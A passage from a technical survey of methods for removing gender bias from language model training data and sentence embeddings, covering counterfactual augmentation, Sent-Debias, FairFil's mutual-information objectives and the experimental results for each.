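Training on swapped pairs removes gender completely only if all the gender information in a text comes from the listed words. For example, suppose that ten biographies mention softball, eight with "she" and two with "he", and that six of them also mention ballet. After augmentation there are twenty biographies, ten with each pronoun, so softball no longer predicts the pronoun. But twelve of the twenty mention ballet, the same proportion as before. A model trained on them can still learn that softball and ballet go together, and so keep a group of words typical of women's biographies.

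Names are the most obvious gender clue missing from the word lists. Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that refer to a named person, to avoid errors like "King Elizabeth". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that this rule can make bias worse. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the copy is identical to the original, so the training data link "he" with "executive" twice. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) adds that real texts contain names, so if a model never trained on swapped names, the old correlations will still appear in its input when people use it.

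Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swap names. They take the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and pair them by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. Pairing by frequency alone could match John with Taylor, a name many men and women share, so the swap would often fail to change the gender. Pairing by gender alone could match James with the much rarer Sybil, and Sybil would then appear mostly in contexts typical of men. A separate tool checks whether words such as "Rose" and "Mark" are used as names in a given sentence.

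They also replaced duplication with substitution, which swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half and keeps only one version. Duplication makes almost every word count an even number, unlike in natural text. Swapping whole documents rather than single sentences keeps the references to a person consistent.

To test the methods, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word vectors on news articles and on Wikipedia, and measured bias with the word-level test that SEAT extends. On the news articles, swapping listed words reduced the effect size for gender and arts or maths from 1.32 to 0.67. But on the careers and family test, which represents gender by first names, the effect size was 1.74 before the swap and 1.79 after. Substitution with names lowered it to 1.45, which is still large.

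Hall Maudslay and colleagues also took the 1,000 words most associated with gender before any treatment, such as those that tend to occur near "she", and sorted them into two clusters by their vectors. They then measured how well the clusters matched the words' original gender associations. The clusters still matched after swapping only listed words, while swapping names as well reduced the match by an average of 49%. This is good evidence against the assumption about listed words, and it suggests that much of the gender signal remains even with 5,000 names. The leakage probes on CVs without names and pronouns support the same conclusion.

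### Adding context with a language model

Swapping words from a list can also produce unnatural sentences. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning on crude swaps damages a model's language ability because the swapped text differs from its pretraining text. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps words in a collection of news commentary, then uses the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context.

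Before fine-tuning, they discard the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the smaller target model. They measure this uncertainty with semantic entropy. Several rephrasings of a sentence are sorted into groups, with two rephrasings in the same group if each implies the other, and the entropy is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the groups. It is 0 if all the rephrasings mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they split into two equally probable meanings.

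Parihar and colleagues tested five language models. The table gives StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores for BERT and GPT-2. SS and CrowS-Pairs should be near 50, and LM and ICAT near 100.

| Model and training | SS | LM | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, word swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
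| GPT-2, unchanged | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, word swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA preserved BERT's language ability much better than word swaps did, lowering its LM score by 1.2 points instead of 11.5. The difference in bias is much smaller. BERT scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 152 of the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs before debiasing, 144 after word swaps and 140 after Context-CDA. After further training to predict occupations from biographies, Context-CDA did about as well as word swaps at narrowing the gap between men and women.

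The experiment does not show how much the counterfactuals contributed. Parihar and colleagues did not train a model on sentences that Llama had rewritten with the gender unchanged, so some of the benefit may come from fluent text of any kind. They also chose the 30% cut-off by comparing scores on the same bias benchmarks.

Context-CDA fine-tunes a language model and does not use its sentences as contrastive pairs. Using them that way would create a new problem, because a rewritten sentence differs from the original in more than gender. If Llama added a family to the woman's story and a promotion to the man's, pulling the two embeddings together would teach the encoder to ignore facts about people's lives that a recruiter may need.

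### Human edits that change the label

A swapped biography should keep its label, but in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted edits that changed the label. They asked crowdworkers to edit film reviews from IMDb so that the other label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The final dataset had 2,440 reviews, each with a revised version.

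Some workers replaced adjectives, while others changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" or put "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Two workers edited each review, and their edits overlapped by only about 25% on average and 16% in the longest reviews. So there are usually many ways to change a review's sentiment, and any one revision includes only some of them.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same for sentence pairs from SNLI. Workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis (the second sentence) to produce each of the other two labels. Three other workers then checked every pair, and the researchers dropped about 9% of the data. The two tasks together cost $10,778.14, at 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check.

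The revised reviews showed how much simple classifiers relied on spurious words. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80.0% accurate on original test reviews but 51.0% accurate on revised ones, no better than guessing. Words such as "romantic" and "horror" had influenced its predictions. The workers left these words alone, so each word appeared about equally often with both labels in the combined data and no longer predicted the label. Training on both versions raised accuracy on the revised reviews to 87.3%.

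BERT depended less on such words, with an accuracy of 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on revised ones. To control for the amount of data, Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on an equal mixture of originals and revisions. The mixture lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews from 90.2% to 88.5% but raised it on revised ones from 86.1% to 95.1%. It also raised accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

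### Automatic edits that change the label

Human edits are expensive, so Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried to find the decisive words automatically. They fit a simple classifier and keep the words with the largest weights. For each word, they look for two sentences with opposite labels that are almost identical once the key word is removed from each, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book." If the similarity of the remaining text, measured with BERT, exceeds 0.95, they treat the word as determining the label. They then replace such words with dictionary antonyms and reverse the label.

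On the film reviews, the method picked 32 words as determining the verdict, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. The annotators found over 280 such words in the whole vocabulary, so the method missed many. The five wrong choices also cause errors, because replacing a word that does not determine the verdict gives the new sentence the wrong label and makes it a false negative in contrastive training.

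| Training data | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Plus automatic edits, words found by the method | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Plus automatic edits, all words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Plus human revisions | 81.8% | 86.9% |

When people choose the words to replace, training on automatic edits gives nearly the same accuracy on the revised test reviews as training on human revisions, but it lowers accuracy on the original reviews by about four points. Wang and Culotta found that accuracy levelled off after about 100 chosen words, and choosing that many takes far less effort than rewriting 1,707 reviews. The method suits reviews because many opinion words have antonyms. It would be harder to apply to natural language inference, where the label depends on how two sentences relate.

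### Comparing edited data with ordinary data

Money spent on editing sentences could buy new ones instead. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the two options for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained separate RoBERTa models on the 8,300 original and revised pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They then tested the models on MNLI, which has more varied texts than the photo captions in SNLI.

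The revised data did better than the 1,700 originals but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. One likely reason is that the revised data was less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary sample, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence.

On one test, models trained on the revised data did worse than even those trained on only the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves its truth unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They still recommend edited sentences for testing models, because small differences help find gaps.

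### Editing only some of the valid features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to explain the disappointing results. Suppose a text says two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children are eating something" follows from it. A worker could make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, a model can learn to rely only on verbs.

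In the model, each text has a label $y$ of 1 or −1 with equal probability. It also has valid features $x_r$, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation may change in new data. With a variance of 1 within each class,

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\,I) \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\,I)$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ determine how strongly the features indicate the label. Write $\mu$ for the two joined together. A linear classifier that minimises squared error has the weights

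$$\hat w = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\mu = \frac{\mu}{1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

so it uses valid and spurious features alike, in proportion to their strength. An ideal edit moves the valid features to the average of the opposite class, a shift of $-2y\mu_r$, and leaves the spurious ones alone. Each value of the spurious features then occurs equally often with both labels, so their weight falls to zero. The remaining weights are $\mu_r/(1+\lVert\mu_r\rVert^2)$, which are the ones an ideal classifier would use.

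Now split the valid features into $x_{r1}$, which the workers edit, and $x_{r2}$, which they don't. The unedited features also occur equally often with both labels, so the classifier drops them along with the spurious ones. For instance, suppose that the verb has a strength of 0.5, the number word 0.87 and a spurious feature 1. The weights are then:

| Training data | Verb | Number word | Spurious feature | Error on new data |
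|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both valid features edited | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the verb edited | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The error is the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's predictions on new texts in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. Here, editing only the verb gives a larger error than not editing at all. More generally, if $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1 and $a=\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ is the edited share of the valid signal, the error is 1/6 for the original texts and $(1-a)/(2(1+a))$ for the partly edited ones. Partial editing therefore increases the error if $a$ is below 0.5. Joshi and He give the threshold as about 0.767, which does not follow from their definitions, but with either figure, editing too little of the valid signal can increase the error.

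Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) had earlier used a similar linear model, in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, to argue that edits identify features worth learning. They reasoned that random noise in the decisive words should hurt a classifier on all text, while noise in the other words should help it on new kinds of text. The two models are compatible, since the edited words can be valid evidence even if other words are too.

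Joshi and He tested their explanation by sorting the revised SNLI pairs by type of edit, such as replacing words, inserting words or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of them, all of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on replaced words from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better to other types, probably because these edits include many kinds of change.

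They ran a similar experiment on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with better results. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replaced phrases from 69.0% to 80.8%, although training on negations still slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words.

Using more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even with the number of training pairs fixed at 1,400. But collecting more revised pairs of the existing kinds helped only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary SNLI pairs did better.

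The revised pairs also strengthened a spurious link between negation and contradiction. Among hypotheses with a word such as "not", the share of contradictions was higher in the revised data than in the originals. Joshi and He tested the models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on revised ones.

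Using edited sentences as negatives in contrastive learning carries the same risk for features the editors don't change. Random sentences in the batch reduce this risk only when the encoder needs those features to tell the sentences apart.

### Guessing the context

Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, identify a problem that can occur even when every edited sentence looks correct. Their example is a model that predicts whether a product review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. They assume that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and that half of each group likes the product.

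| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Suppose an editor must rewrite a positive review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite about the product. Nine times out of ten the reviewer is sincere, so the editor writes a negative version. But the reviewer could also be a sarcastic person who disliked the product and would have written a neutral review after liking it. An encoder trained on the editor's version learns to represent positive and negative reviews alike, but that pair doesn't train it to represent the neutral review the same way.

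Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context never imposes a stronger invariance than considering every context, and in general imposes a weaker one. The proof applies whether a person, an algorithm or a language model makes the guess. In their review example, the harm from guessing depends on the data. A neutral review in the training set would get a positive counterfactual, which would still connect the two tones. But only one review in twenty comes from a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product, so a small dataset might contain few such reviews, or none for a given product. Mouli and colleagues suggest sampling several contexts in proportion to their probability, or telling human editors which context to assume.

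Gender swaps raise a similar question about which other details should change. In "She won the final of the 100 metres in 10.9 seconds", an editor can change "she" to "he", but 10.9 seconds would rarely win a major men's final. One editor might change the time and another might keep it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, warns that if annotators settle such questions by intuition, it is hard to know what robustness the resulting data can guarantee. In Context-CDA, Llama makes these choices.

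### Getting more from the pairs

One response to the negative results is to write less restricted counterfactuals. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses a language model to go beyond minimal edits, and in some sentiment tests the generated sentences work as well as human revisions. Joshi and He suggest having a generative model fill gaps at different places in a sentence, so that the edits cover more features. People would then only label the results.

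Another response is to keep the counterfactual pairs but change how the classifier is trained. Ordinary training uses the labels of both versions of a text but not the fact that they form a pair. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) uses this fact by adding an objective that aligns the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest with the difference between the two versions.

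Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the neglect of unedited features myopia and work out when it matters. Let $\Phi_e$, $\Phi_u$ and $\Phi_r$ be the weights an ordinary classifier gives to the edited valid features, the unedited valid features and the spurious features. Measured by how closely its weights align with the ideal ones, a classifier trained on edited pairs is better than one trained on the originals if

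$$\frac{\lVert\Phi_u\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_e\rVert^2} < \frac{\lVert\Phi_r\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_e\rVert^2+\lVert\Phi_u\rVert^2}$$

With the strengths in Joshi and He's model, this condition also requires edits to cover more than half of the valid signal. Fan and colleagues expect sentiment analysis to meet this kind of condition more often than inference does, because a review has fewer kinds of valid evidence. This fits the results so far, which are better for reviews than for inference.

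Their remedy adds two terms to the usual prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_P$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_P+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRM}}+\beta\,\lVert h_\perp-h^*_\perp\rVert^2$$

The IRM (invariant risk minimisation) term treats the originals and the edits as two separate environments and penalises a model that would need a different final classifier in each. The originals can then keep the model using valid features that the edits alone would suppress. In the last term, $h_\perp$ and $h^*_\perp$ are the parts of the two texts' embeddings that do not affect the predicted label, and training pulls these parts together. The rest of the embedding can change with the label. The counterfactual is therefore treated as partly a positive and partly a negative, since part of its embedding has to match the original's and part has to differ.

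The method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.0 to 5.9 points. RoBERTa improved from 91.6% to 93.0% with human-revised reviews, from 83.8% to 88.8% with automatically edited reviews in the style of Wang and Culotta, and from 71.0% to 72.7% with revised inference pairs.

Fan and colleagues also found that revised data generally did better than the same amount of original data, even for inference. Huang and colleagues got a conflicting result with the same revised pairs and model. Differences in training settings might explain this, since both comparisons use small datasets on which results vary from run to run. The evidence for using revised pairs is fairly strong for sentiment, but it is still doubtful whether they help more than ordinary examples for inference.

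### Accepting or rejecting a counterfactual

The following checks apply to gender swaps and label changes, whether a person, a word list or a language model wrote the sentence.

1. **Does every reference agree?** Reject a sentence in which a name, pronoun, title or grammatical ending still has the old gender, as in "Anthony … herself".
2. **Could the sentence be true?** *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models resolve pronouns, rejects counterfactuals that contradict common knowledge, such as a historical figure of the wrong gender. The pregnant male nurse would probably fail this check too.
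3. **Does the intended label clearly apply?** For a gender swap, the label should stay the same. For a changed review, a second person should be able to name the new label without seeing the original. *Counter-GAP* also rejects sentences whose correct answer has become unclear.
4. **Did anything else change?** Compare the two versions word by word. Reject a rewritten biography that adds or removes facts about the person, unless the swap itself requires the change.
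5. **Does the original have more than one plausible reading?** If so, write a counterfactual for each likely reading, or leave the sentence out.
6. **Do the edits vary?** Count the types of edit in the whole dataset. If most contradictions come from adding "not", ask for other kinds of change before using the data.
7. **Can a classifier spot the edited sentences?** Train one to separate originals from counterfactuals. BERT did this with 77.3% accuracy on the human-revised film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. If the counterfactuals are to be negatives, such traces of editing can become a shortcut, like the style of negatives written by a language model.

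## FairFil: training a filter on a frozen encoder

FairFil uses gender-swapped sentences as positives but does not retrain the encoder. Cheng and colleagues put a small neural network, which they call a fair filter, on top of a pretrained encoder such as BERT and train only the filter. The filter maps each BERT embedding to a new one that should contain less information about gender. The main advantage is that this takes less compute than retraining the encoder. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) estimate that training an encoder like BERT takes several weeks on hundreds of machines. Their own method, Sent-Debias, also leaves the encoder unchanged, and FairFil is a response to it.

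### Sent-Debias

Sent-Debias assumes that gender occupies the same few directions in the embedding of every sentence. It finds those directions and subtracts them, in four steps:

1. Choose words that indicate gender. Liang and colleagues used ten pairs, including "man" and "woman", "his" and "her", and "John" and "Mary".
2. Find sentences that contain these words in five collections of text (Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from the TV series *Friends* and spoken video reviews), and write each sentence in a male and a female version.
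3. Encode both versions and find the directions in which they differ most.
4. Subtract from every new embedding its component along those directions.

The third step uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Subtracting the average of a pair from both of its embeddings leaves only the difference that the swap made, and PCA then looks for the directions that these differences have in common. (The formula in the paper subtracts the average of all sentences of one gender instead. That would remove the average difference between the genders before the search began, so it is probably a misprint.)

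If PCA returns the directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$, each of length 1, the debiased version of an embedding $h$ is

$$\hat h = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle h, v_j\rangle\, v_j$$

where $\langle h, v_j\rangle$ is the dot product. For example, with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding (1, 2), the dot product is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 times the direction leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The result is perpendicular to the gender direction.

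Sent-Debias lowered BERT's average SEAT effect size from 0.354 to 0.256 when Liang and colleagues estimated the bias directions from natural sentences, but only to 0.298 when they used bland templates such as "This is a man". Applying an older debiasing method to BERT's word vectors and averaging them gave 0.861, much worse than BERT without debiasing. Sent-Debias can also overcorrect. On the SEAT test that links words like "man" and "woman" to careers and family, the effect size went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

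Liang and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. The method subtracts gender from every sentence, including "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning. They also had to estimate the directions again each time they fine-tuned BERT.

### The case against a linear gender direction

Cheng and colleagues object that Sent-Debias makes a strong assumption of linearity, and that its directions depend heavily on the training sentences and on how many directions the user subtracts. Suppose that swapping the gender moves the embeddings of sentences about work along one direction and those of sentences about sport along another. Subtracting only the first direction leaves gender information in the embeddings of sentences about sport. Covering many subjects would take many directions, and subtracting each one also removes any other information along it.

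Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, tested how much gender information linear methods leave behind. They put occupations into neutral sentences, froze BERT and trained two predictors, a linear one and a small network with three hidden layers. Each predictor estimated from the embedding how strongly people associate the occupation with men or women. A larger error means the predictor detected less bias, and always guessing the average gives an error of 0.0197.

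| Embeddings | Error of the linear predictor | Error of the small network |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0047 | 0.0018 |
| BERT with Sent-Debias | 0.0046 | 0.0020 |
| BERT with Null-It-Out | 0.0157 | 0.0021 |

Null-It-Out, another method from 2020, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute and then removes the direction the classifier used. Afterwards, the linear predictor fails, but the small network predicts nearly as well as before, which supports Cheng and colleagues' argument. The Sent-Debias result is less clear evidence because even the linear predictor was unaffected, so Sent-Debias may have removed the wrong directions or too few. The test is also demanding, since a network that can identify the occupation from the embedding could learn each occupation's rating separately.

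Linear subtraction may still work if it removes enough. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) assume, like Liang and colleagues, that the unwanted information lies within a linear subspace. But they choose the subspace by a stricter criterion, that the male and female embeddings should have the same distribution after it is removed, and they let the user set how many dimensions to remove. They report better erasure than earlier nonlinear methods but consider the general problem largely unsolved.

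### Training the filter

Cheng and colleagues train the filter on batches of 128 sentences, each of which contains at least one gendered word. Each batch goes through six steps:

1. Swap the gendered words in every sentence $x_i$ to make a copy $x_i'$, using the same word pairs as Sent-Debias.
2. Encode both versions with BERT, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Pass both embeddings through the filter to get $d_i$ and $d_i'$.
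4. Estimate how much information $d_i$ and $d_i'$ share.
5. Estimate how much information $d_i$ shares with a gendered word from the original sentence.
6. Adjust the filter to raise the estimate from step 4 and lower the one from step 5.

The filter is a single layer that multiplies the BERT embedding by a matrix, adds a vector and sets any negative results to zero. If the output has 768 dimensions, like the input, the filter has about 590,000 weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT.

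Cheng and colleagues trained FairFil on 183,060 sentences from the five collections that Liang and colleagues used. They made ten passes through the sentences with a learning rate of 0.00001, for a total of about 14,300 updates. They also trained on subsets drawn from 13,750 Wikipedia sentences. When both methods had only a fifth of those sentences, FairFil reduced bias more than Sent-Debias.

Cheng and colleagues assume that only the listed words cause the bias in a sentence's embedding, but the leakage probes on cleaned biographies contradict this. Training doesn't push the filter to remove a clue such as "softball", which appears in both the sentence and its counterfactual copy.

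### Mutual information

Steps 4 and 5 estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. For two variables $x$ and $y$, it is

$$I(x;y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of a pair of values, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities of each value separately. The sum runs over all pairs of values, and for continuous variables such as embeddings it becomes an integral. If the variables are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

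If two fair coins always land on the same side, each of the two possible outcomes has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent coins. The ratio is 2, so the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the coins always land on opposite sides, the mutual information is still 0.69 nats, because either coin still reveals the other. Mutual information measures how predictable one variable is from the other, whether or not they are alike.

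Computing mutual information directly requires the probability distributions, but researchers have only samples of the embeddings. FairFil therefore uses two estimators. It raises mutual information by maximizing a lower bound, because the true value must be at least as high. Lowering mutual information requires an upper bound, because reducing a lower bound could leave the true value unchanged.

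### The InfoNCE estimator

The lower bound is InfoNCE, the same quantity that SimCSE uses as a loss. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, showed that the mutual information is at least the logarithm of the batch size minus the loss. Cheng and colleagues write the estimator as

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{NCE}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{g(d_i,\,d_i')}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{g(d_i,\,d_j')}}$$

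Here $N$ is the batch size and $g$ is a score for how well two embeddings go together. The positive for each sentence is its own swapped copy, and the negatives are the swapped copies of the other 127 sentences.

The estimate cannot exceed ln 128, or about 4.85 nats, however much information the embeddings share. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that the InfoNCE objective does not equal the true mutual information for any finite number of samples. This part of FairFil is better understood as a contrastive loss than as an estimate of mutual information.

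SimCSE scores a pair by cosine similarity divided by a temperature, so its loss is low only if the positive is closer than the negatives. In FairFil, the score $g$ is a two-layer neural network that takes both embeddings and returns a number, and it is trained together with the filter. A learned score makes sense for estimating mutual information, because the bound is tightest when the score can represent any relationship between the two embeddings. But a positive pair can then score highly without being close together.

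### The CLUB estimator

The upper bound is CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, had proposed a year before FairFil. For variables $x$ and $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{CLUB}}(x;y)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\log p(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}[\log p(y\mid x)]$$

The first average is over real pairs and the second is over values of $x$ and $y$ drawn independently. If $x$ helps to predict $y$, real pairs have higher conditional probabilities than random ones and the difference is positive. Subtracting the true mutual information from this bound leaves

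$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\big[\log p(y)-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

Since $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y\mid x)$ over $x$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, this remainder is never negative. CLUB is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal only if $x$ and $y$ are independent.

In FairFil, $x$ is the filtered embedding $d_i$ and $y$ is $w_i$, BERT's input vector for a gendered word in the sentence, such as "he". The probability of $w_i$ given $d_i$ is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues approximate it with a function $q_\theta$. This is a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from small neural networks that take $d_i$ as input. The estimate for a batch is

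$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{CLUB}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log q_\theta(w_i\mid d_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(w_j\mid d_i)\Big]$$

For example, a batch might contain one sentence with "he" and one with "she". If $\log q_\theta$ is −1 for the correct word and −3 for the other in each sentence, the average is −2 and the estimate is −1 − (−2) = 1 nat. When the two words are equally common, the mutual information between word and embedding is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the estimate is above the true value, as an upper bound should be.

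Because $q_\theta$ only approximates the real probabilities, CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If $q_\theta$ gave every word the same probability, the estimate would be 0 even for an embedding full of gender information. Cheng and colleagues therefore train $q_\theta$ to predict the words in each batch before updating the filter. The CLUB paper proves that the estimate stays an upper bound, or close to the true value, if $q_\theta$ is accurate enough.

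The approximation works much like a leakage probe that keeps retraining as the filter changes, so a low estimate may only mean that this predictor failed. The vector for "father" represents parenthood as well as maleness, so the CLUB term also penalises the filter for keeping the information that a sentence is about a parent. The InfoNCE term rewards keeping that information, because the swapped copy contains "mother".

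The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathcal{I}_{\text{NCE}}+\beta\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{CLUB}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the CLUB term. Cheng and colleagues also tested the filter with the InfoNCE term alone.

### Whether the InfoNCE term rewards keeping gender

Cheng and colleagues picture $d$ and $d'$ as two overlapping circles. The overlap is the meaning that the sentence and its copy share, and the parts outside it are bias. On this view, enlarging the overlap reduces the bias.

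This picture has a problem that Cheng and colleagues do not discuss. The argument is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental finding. The swap always reverses the gender, so the original's gender determines the copy's, and gender is part of the information the two embeddings share. If half the sentences are male and the rest of the text gives no clue to gender, a filter that keeps gender gives up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, more mutual information between $d$ and $d'$ than one that drops it. With a 70:30 split, the maximum gain is about 0.61 nats.

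The learned score makes this possible. In a batch that contains only "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse", the copies are the same two sentences in the opposite order, so "He is a nurse" has "She is a nurse" as its positive and an exact duplicate of itself as its negative. The table compares two filters, assuming the one that keeps gender gives the two sentences a cosine similarity of 0.6.

| Filter | Loss with a learned score | Loss with cosine similarity (temperature 0.05) |
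|---|---|---|
| Drops gender | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Keeps gender | Close to 0 | 8.0 |

If the filter removes gender, all four texts get the same embedding and no score can do better than chance. If the filter keeps gender, a learned score can bring the loss close to zero by scoring pairs of opposite gender high and pairs of the same gender low. With cosine similarity, the duplicate scores 1 and the positive only 0.6, so the loss heavily penalises keeping gender. The counterfactual is a positive with either score, but only cosine similarity trains the filter to ignore the change of gender.

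The reward for keeping the attribute is smaller with more than two groups. Cheng and colleagues give religion as another topic for their method, with four religions. If all four are equally common and the copy gets one of the other three at random, knowing that the original mentions Islam reveals only that the copy does not. The mutual information between the original's religion and the copy's is then ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29 nats. Choosing the copy's religion at random from all four would reduce it to zero. Similarly, swapping a sentence's gender with probability one half would remove the reward for keeping gender, but with a learned score it would not give the filter a reason to drop gender either.

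Kenneweg and colleagues avoid the problem by minimising the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its swapped copy instead of using a score. Any difference due to gender then raises the loss. Because giving every text the same embedding would also minimise this distance, they train BERT on another task at the same time. Unlike FairFil, this method changes the encoder. When they applied it during additional pretraining, the small network's error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0159, close to the 0.0197 it would get by always guessing the average.

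### How strong the reward is in practice

The reward of 0.69 nats is an upper limit, and there are two reasons to expect a much weaker effect in FairFil. The first is that the filter hardly needs gender to recognise the positive. Identifying one sentence among 183,060 takes about 12.1 nats, while the estimate for a batch of 128 cannot exceed 4.85. For most sentences, subject matter is enough to pick out the right copy, so the loss can be almost zero without using gender. As in SimCSE, gender would matter mostly when near-identical sentences share a batch.

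The second is that contrastive training does not reliably maximise mutual information even when it could. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, cut images of handwritten digits in half and trained encoders to match the top half with the bottom half. In one experiment, they added the same random noise to both halves, so an encoder that kept the noise would have preserved more mutual information. Their encoder initially kept nearly all the information in its input. As training went on, however, the input became steadily harder to reconstruct from the embedding, which they interpret as the encoder suppressing much of the noise. A filter might suppress gender in the same way.

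Another experiment by Tschannen and colleagues supports using a simpler score. When they used a neural network as the score, as FairFil does, a classifier trained on the embeddings was barely more accurate than one trained on the raw pixels. Simpler scores gave clearly better embeddings, although the network gave a tighter bound on mutual information in one of the two estimators they tried.

A more recent method avoids the problem by changing what the embedding has to predict. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, look for the embedding $Z$ that solves

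$$\max_{e}\; I(X;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z=e(X),\;\; Z \text{ independent of } C$$

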